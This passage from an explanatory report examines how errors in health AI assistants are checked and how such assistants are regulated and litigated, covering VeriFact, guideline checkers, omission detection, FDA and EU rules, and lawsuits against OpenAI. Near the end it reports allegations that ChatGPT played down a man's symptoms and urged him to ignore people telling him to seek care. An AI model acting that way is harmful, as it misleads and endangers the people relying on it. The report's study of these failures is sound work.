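| Her record lists ibuprofen | Ibuprofen on the medication list | Supported |
| She started it in May | No start date | Absent |

The best-known system of this kind for patient records is Stanford's VeriFact, which carries out the first three steps. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025, *VeriFact*) tested it on summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each of about 13,000 statements, and the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the first round of labelling, which explains why hospitals want software to do this work.

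The table shows the results for summaries written by a language model.

| | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

For the version in *NEJM AI*, Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives a figure of 93.2%. The results support the conclusion that VeriFact does about as well as one clinician. Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician, but one column measures VeriFact's agreement with a consensus of clinicians, while the other measures clinicians' agreement with each other. A consensus removes individual mistakes, so a clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with one colleague.

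High agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are true. Chung and colleagues show one summary in which VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims as supported. If those labels were right, a program that labelled every claim as supported would have scored 90%. Possible errors are harder to judge, even for clinicians. Among single claims that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement between clinicians was only 34%.

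VeriFact was poor at distinguishing claims that the patient's record contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. A contradicted claim needs correcting, but one missing from the record may be something the patient said. If a patient types that she started ibuprofen in May, the checker should count her message as evidence.

The check also depends on retrieval. VeriFact's agreement improved as it retrieved more facts for each claim, and was still improving at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Changing how the facts were dated or ordered made little difference, which suggests that the model made little use of timing. Such a checker might accept outdated facts, as the one used for BRIE could.

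A model can make mistakes when splitting text into claims, before any comparison starts. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test can't show. *FactEHR*, a dataset of 2,168 clinical notes split into facts, found large differences between models. Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini.

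The evidence has other limits. In the 2025 tests, the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims. The records come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and leave out many types of notes, according to *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026).

### Checks against guidelines

VeriFact checks facts about the patient but not general medical claims. Two studies have tested ways to check those claims against medical literature, but neither compared answers with a patient's record.

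Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, tested a system that checks answers about cancer against medical guidelines and rewrites claims it labels false, for up to three rounds. On three sets of questions, it improved 12% to 40% of the answers and made up to 8% of them worse. It did best on real cases that specialists had discussed at tumour board meetings, but even there it detected only 44% of the false claims. The process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone.

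*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, November 2026) looked much more closely at the checker's own mistakes. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from four European heart guidelines. The researchers ran this three times with each of four retrieval methods, producing 1,920 checked answers. They then reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had flagged in the first round.

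| What the review found | Flagged claims |
|---|---|
| A real error | 284 |
| A mistake by the checker | 235 |
| A claim that another source supports | 50 |
| A claim from a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Fewer than half of the flags were right. The best retrieval method, which searched only the relevant section of the guideline, reached 50.6%. But the researchers had written each question from a known section, which gave this method an advantage a real assistant wouldn't have.

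When the checker flagged a correct claim, GPT-5.4 sometimes introduced a real error by rewriting it. Of the 49 real errors that were still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the correction step. This is a good reason to withhold a disputed claim or send it to a person instead of rewriting it automatically.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a real error, but this counts only errors that the checker was still flagging. A physician also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, and from this the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. That is about 452 claims, though the estimate is rough, with a range of 95 to 963. If that is right, there was almost one undetected error for every four answers, and the checker flagged fewer than four in ten of the original errors. The five errors the physician found were fairly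 small, such as a heart-rate limit of 175 instead of 170.

A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run cost less than two cents per answer.

The system skipped claims about the individual patient because a guideline can't confirm them. An assistant that reads patient records therefore needs to have its claims checked against both guidelines and the patient's record. Even then, "ibuprofen can help back pain" and "you have back pain" would each pass, although together they suggest taking ibuprofen, which is bad advice for a man with kidney disease.

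### Fixed rules for emergency values

For a few clear dangers, software can apply a fixed rule instead of relying on the model's judgement. For example, if a potassium result from the last 24 hours is 6.5 mmol/L or higher, the app tells the user to get emergency care. Laboratories use similar limits, called critical values, to decide when to phone a doctor.

Suppose the woman's next test shows a potassium level of 6.7. The model might correctly explain that reduced kidney function can raise potassium, but wrongly suggest an appointment next week. With the rule, she gets the emergency message whatever the model writes.

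The rule still needs the right unit and date. A glucose of 20 mmol/L is very high, but a rule written for mg/dL, the usual unit in the United States, would treat 20 as dangerously low. If the user types a result instead of importing it, a model may have to extract the number and could misread it.

A limit can also miss a sick patient whose results fall just outside it. In the ChatGPT Health test, the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis had ketones of 2.8 and a blood pH of 7.31. Common diagnostic limits are 3.0 or higher for ketones and below 7.30 for pH, so a rule using either would have missed him. A lower ketone limit for people with type 1 diabetes would have caught him, but it would also send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

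The asthma patient's carbon dioxide of 46 is dangerous during an attack but normal for some people with chronic lung disease, so that rule would also have to check for an attack. A rule for a heart rate of 150 at rest won't trigger if the watch has labelled the man at his desk as "running". Rules should therefore only make the advice more urgent. If none triggers, the system shouldn't present that to the model as a sign that the patient is safe.

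### An answer with no false sentences

Suppose the woman, whose record lists a penicillin allergy, gets a prescription and asks, "Is this antibiotic okay for me?" The assistant answers, "Your clinic prescribed amoxicillin yesterday for a sinus infection. The dose is 500 mg three times a day. Your latest eGFR is 58, and amoxicillin doesn't usually need a lower dose at that level."

Her record and the drug's label support every sentence in the answer. But amoxicillin is a penicillin, and a severe allergic reaction could kill her. A statement-by-statement check would give this answer a perfect score because it tests only the claims in the answer, and none of them mentions an allergy. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact can't detect omissions, which were the main failure in BRIE.

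Asking a second model to check for errors worked better for added or altered facts than for missing ones in a test by Fox and colleagues. They used notes written from consultations and tried eight versions of the checking prompt. They gave the model pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often it scored the flawed note lower. Depending on the prompt, it did so in 79% to 94% of pairs for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for missing facts, where 50% is chance.

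Omissions are hard to detect because a missing fact leaves no text for the model to examine. Detection clearly improved when the model first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions. Fox works for the company Composo. The team has released its test cases and prompts.

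A medical record contains far more facts than a consultation, so someone has to decide which ones to check for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians name the key facts for each case, and several models vote on whether the summary contains them. The models agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. But clinicians can't name the key facts for every question a patient asks.

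Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, use doctors' past summaries to find omissions in AI-written ones. They trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in the summary. For a new patient, a second model checks whether the 100 highest-ranked sentences appear in the AI's summary. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the flagged omissions. At least one considered the omission important in 56.4% of cases, but both did in only 28.4%.

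On average, the top 100 contained only about half of the sentences that mattered, so OmitEHR never checked the rest. It also learns from what doctors usually include, so it may repeat their habits.

For the antibiotic question, a short fixed list of things to check would work better. Whenever an answer discusses taking a drug, software could look up the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medications, and hold back the answer if it doesn't address a conflict. The allergy check would be quick because allergies have their own resource type in FHIR, but it would miss an allergy that appears only in a doctor's note.

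### Models as graders and the cost of false alarms

Most of these checks use one model to grade another, and how well this works depends on the task. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model graders in health care, describes a test in which a model's ratings of record summaries agreed strongly with those of clinicians. The model took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes. Such ratings cover general qualities like accuracy and organisation, so this agreement doesn't show that the model would detect an allergy missing from a summary.

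DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested model graders on answers to patients' questions and found that the graders were little better than chance at identifying incomplete answers. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked them at random. When a model and a clinician both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

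False alarms take up clinicians' time, and too many will teach them to ignore the warnings. How many of the flags are right depends on how common the error is:

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the share of answers with an omission, *s* is the share of those that the check flags, and *f* is the share of complete answers that it flags by mistake. Fox and colleagues tested a version with *s* at 24.6% and *f* at 2.7%. If 20% of answers have an omission, about 69% of its flags are right. If the assistant improves and only 2% of answers have an omission, that figure falls to 16%, although the check hasn't changed.

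Requiring a system to miss fewer omissions can also make it flag more sentences than a reader can manage. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) capped the average share of omissions their system could leave unflagged at 15%. To stay within that limit on long documents, the system had to highlight 62% to 72% of the source sentences. For one set of discharge records, this meant about 236 sentences per patient, which is nearly as much work as reading the whole record.

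### Clinician review

Clinicians miss some wrong answers, partly because they tend to trust the AI too much. In a small study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians looked for missing information in 75 reviews. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With CARE's highlights, either the clinicians or CARE marked 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the clinicians themselves marked only 60.3%, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance. The study didn't show that the final summaries were better.

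Reviewers can catch more errors by starting with the claims that two models disagree about. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rechecked some of the claims that the first checker had accepted. The physician found errors in 3 of the 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed, compared with 2 of the 89 it accepted.

A member of the public usually has no clinician to review the answer. The assistant could at least check for a mistake at the last step, when the user acts on the answer, by asking what they plan to do. If the woman replies that she will take naproxen instead of ibuprofen, the assistant can warn her before she does.

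### After release and after each update

An update can change both the mistakes an assistant makes and those a checker catches. When Vladika and colleagues compared models in their system, Gemma 3 27B detected 46% of the false claims, while MedGemma 27B, a medical version of the same model, detected 83%. A newer model can also do worse. Without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5 accepted more false medical details than GPT-4o.

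Thresholds chosen for one setting may not work in another. None of the thresholds Fox and colleagues set on their benchmark carried over to real notes from commercial scribes. Bedi and colleagues advise resetting CARE's thresholds with local examples for each new use.

After an update, the developer should rerun the same questions on the complete system, including retrieval, rules and checkers. A small test won't be enough to detect a rise in serious errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% of answers, the developer would need about 2,300 separate answers before the update and as many after it. Using the same questions both times can reduce that number.

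Tests before release don't cover everything people will ask. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine* concludes that benchmarks are not enough for monitoring how clinicians use such a tool. A hospital can also check a random sample of real answers every week, including ones that no user complained about and no checker flagged.

If the checker raises half as many flags after an update, the assistant may have improved, or the checker may have become worse at finding errors. To tell the difference, the developer can plant known mistakes in copies of real answers, for example by changing an eGFR or deleting an allergy, and count how many the checker still catches.

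## Who must test these assistants, and who answers for errors?

A company's stated purpose for a health assistant mainly determines whether it has to show that the assistant is safe before selling it. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require evidence before riskier ones go on sale. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, is not a device.

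Two apps could therefore run the same model on the same watch data but fall under different rules. An app that offers to show how sleep affects your resting heart rate is a wellness product, while one that offers to tell you whether you have heart disease is a medical device. FDA regulations also let the agency infer a product's purpose from its design and how the company sells it, so the company's wording alone doesn't determine which rules apply. The dispute over health assistants is about how far that inference should go.

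### Wellness products

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on two kinds of health software. Guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies which rules the agency intends to enforce.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products for purposes like fitness, sleep and stress. Under it, a watch may estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the maker intends the number only for wellness and the product doesn't prompt any specific medical action. The FDA had earlier warned the company WHOOP that its blood-pressure feature was a medical device, whatever the company called it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe the new policy as a swing to the opposite extreme.

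A wellness product is allowed to tell users that seeing a professional could help, but not to name a disease or call a result abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger, writing on a law firm's blog, expect this to confuse users, because they would be told to get advice without learning why.

Under these limits, an assistant could tell the man who runs at lunchtime that his resting heart rate has risen by four beats since last year, but it couldn't tell the woman with the kidney result that an eGFR of 58 is low and may be a sign of kidney disease. Such explanations are a large part of the reason to connect a medical record, so an assistant that reads records would be hard to fit into the wellness policy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI-enabled products.

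### The same warning for a doctor and a patient

The second guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains when software that advises clinicians is not a device. It has to meet four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a test or sensor
- it works from medical information, such as laboratory results and notes
- it supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing it
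- it lets the clinician check the basis for each recommendation

Summaries of patient data and warnings about drug allergies can qualify. Scout's citations fit the last condition well, because a clinician can open the source of every claim. But a tool that alerts a clinician to a possible stroke is a device, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning.

The condition on sensor data is harder to apply. The FDA treats a single lab glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern. A tool that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly heart rates is therefore a device, while one that suggests follow-up options based on a lung patient's average daily steps is not necessarily one.

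The January revision also loosened the rules for tools that give a single recommendation, which the FDA had treated as devices. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure and smoking can qualify, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had sometimes been too strict with low-risk software. But they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and note that it made the changes without asking for public comment.

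The exemption for clinical tools doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers. The FDA says such products "meet the definition of a device". For example, an assistant that detects a conflict between a patient's new antibiotic and her penicillin allergy may be exempt if it warns her doctor, but it is a device if it gives her the same warning.

### Where Health in ChatGPT falls

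On that reading, an assistant that uses a person's record to advise whether they should go to an emergency department looks like a device, but the FDA may not review it. The agency still has older policies of not regulating some patient software, which in its 2022 policy on mobile apps includes questionnaires that ask about symptoms and recommend a type of health facility. A developer could argue that a chatbot does the same job. But a fixed questionnaire always gives the same advice for the same answers, so a company can test it far more completely than a chatbot.

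OpenAI states that Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* doesn't expect the FDA ever to regulate ChatGPT itself, because it isn't intended for medical use, but he could imagine the agency regulating a similar product sold to clinicians for diagnosis. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview.

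Ramaswamy and colleagues, who ran the January triage test, judged ChatGPT Health by what it does. It told people how urgently to seek care, and often understated the urgency in two emergencies. The researchers called for prospective testing before companies offer AI triage widely to consumers. A statement about intended use wouldn't help a man with a worsening asthma attack if the assistant told him to wait for an appointment.

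Their test asked ChatGPT to choose a level of urgency, so it is better evidence of how the product behaves than of what OpenAI intends. The product's design is better evidence of intent. OpenAI invites users to compare new test results with old ones, and ChatGPT can send an update unprompted when new records arrive or it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. A message that a kidney result has worsened and needs a doctor's attention would be very close to the alerts that the FDA excludes from its wellness policy.

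The researchers' description of how people use the product is better than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's has more practical effect for now. US health-privacy rules (HIPAA) apply to health providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, so they generally don't cover consumer apps either.

### Fewer exemptions in Europe

European Union law also starts from the maker's intended purpose, as shown in the product's label, instructions and advertising. The main difference is that under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment must normally be approved by an independent body before sale. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause death.

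The EU has no general exemption for tools whose reasoning a clinician can check. In 2017, its highest court ruled under an earlier version of the law that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect unsafe drug combinations or excessive doses. The FDA can exempt software that gives a clinician the same kind of warning.

A disclaimer could still matter in Europe, since the maker's own statements define the product's purpose. Health in ChatGPT is available only in the United States, so this hasn't yet been tested in its case.

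### What the FDA might require

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no rules and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA's discussion paper proposes ranking each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In examples reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though both functions only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer doesn't make the advice less directive. Innolitics also says that functions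 for patients may rank higher for potential harm because patients can't check the output.

All this would apply only to products that already count as devices, so ChatGPT's place in the ranking won't matter if the FDA continues to treat it as something else.

For products that do count, the FDA is considering tests modelled on how clinicians qualify. A company would first benchmark the finished product, including its instructions and data connections, rather than the underlying model alone. According to Innolitics, the benchmarks would check whether the product recognises emergencies, resists giving false reassurance as a conversation goes on, asks follow-up questions and adjusts doses for poor kidney function. Sending everyone to hospital would also count as a failure.

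The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. It could use past patients' questions, hire actors to play patients, or run the assistant alongside normal care without showing anyone its answers. Only some products would need a study that follows real users.

The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but none with generative AI. Innolitics counts one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two may be using different definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

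Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. By early November, patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments, and the FDA had not yet developed its policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

### The case against review before sale

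People can't benefit from a product while they wait for it to be reviewed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed review system could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents businesses, including developers of AI models, but its concern about delay is valid.

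Frequent updates are a harder problem. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues that a study done before sale tests one version of a model, months before launch. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested Health in ChatGPT in January, and OpenAI had redesigned it by July. OpenAI says that flagged factual problems in its health answers fell sharply within two months. If so, a six-month review of every update would have kept people on a worse model.

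Some updates make a model worse. GPT-5, for example, accepted more false medical details than GPT-4o. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Under such a trade, companies might have to repeat the benchmarks regularly and have clinicians review samples of real answers. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring may require new legal powers.

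Monitoring also finds errors only after people have received them. Roughly 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If one in 100,000 of them got seriously harmful advice, that would be 3,000 people a week until someone noticed and fixed the problem. And OpenAI might never hear about a patient who followed bad advice and stayed at home.

The best argument against review concerns people who can't easily see a doctor. For someone who has to wait three weeks for an appointment, the alternative to the assistant may be only an internet search. Blocking Health wouldn't stop that person from pasting test results into an ordinary chatbot, perhaps without the earlier results that put them in context.

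This argument is stronger for explaining a cholesterol result than for deciding whether chest pain can wait. In the UK experiment by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than people without one. A regulator could let companies offer explanations without testing but require testing for advice on urgency, though a single conversation can easily move from explanation to such advice.

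As a compromise, a regulator could require independent tests during a limited release, before a wider launch. OpenAI's release, for example, started with a small group of users in January. The FDA already has a pilot programme, TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale. One participant offers therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

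### Developers or doctors

When a clinician uses an assistant, the developer, the hospital and the clinician can all contribute to an error. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

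Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, divides the work differently. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

Some shared responsibility seems unavoidable, because only the developer can know in advance that the model will change, while the hospital may decide which notes the model receives. Relying only on the clinician's final check would be a poor solution, since even the trained physicians in the Lahore trial did worse when the AI's advice contained planted errors.

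Many developers of health assistants build on another company's model, which that company can change without involving them. The FDA has suggested that model makers could file confidential information about their models for the agency to consult. Filing would be voluntary, and a model maker with no medical product of its own may see little reason to do it.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

Courts may decide some of these questions before the FDA does. The suits below contain allegations, not findings.

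In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs (a pulmonary embolism) nearly killed him. He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

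EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that ChatGPT first told Winters to see a physician, but in later conversations allegedly dropped that advice, recommended specific drugs, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. If this is accurate, the court may have to decide how much an early disclaimer counts when later answers contradict it. Winters would also have to show that the answers caused the delay.

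State governments have instead mainly accused OpenAI of misleading consumers. Florida sued in June. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice, among other harms.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article, lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws. Dangerous medical advice is one of several allegations, and much of the case concerns children, suicide and violence.

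OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It said it will keep adding safeguards and working with states on industry-wide rules. OpenAI mostly addressed the claims about children and said little about medical advice.

Consumer protection law applies whether or not ChatGPT is a medical device, so the states can argue that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety even if the FDA never regulates it. A disclaimer may help OpenAI here too, but the states can compare it with the company's other public statements.

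In the published accounts of these suits, no allegation involves an answer based on connected records. Winters had his embolism in 2025, before OpenAI launched Health, so the conversations that preceded it couldn't have used the product.

Connected records could also matter in a case against OpenAI. Suppose the man with the sore back damaged his kidneys after ChatGPT told him that ibuprofen was fine. If he had typed only his question, OpenAI could say that ChatGPT couldn't have known about his kidney disease. If he had connected his kidney clinic's records, OpenAI's systems would have held the specialist's warning, and he could ask why the answer didn't mention it.
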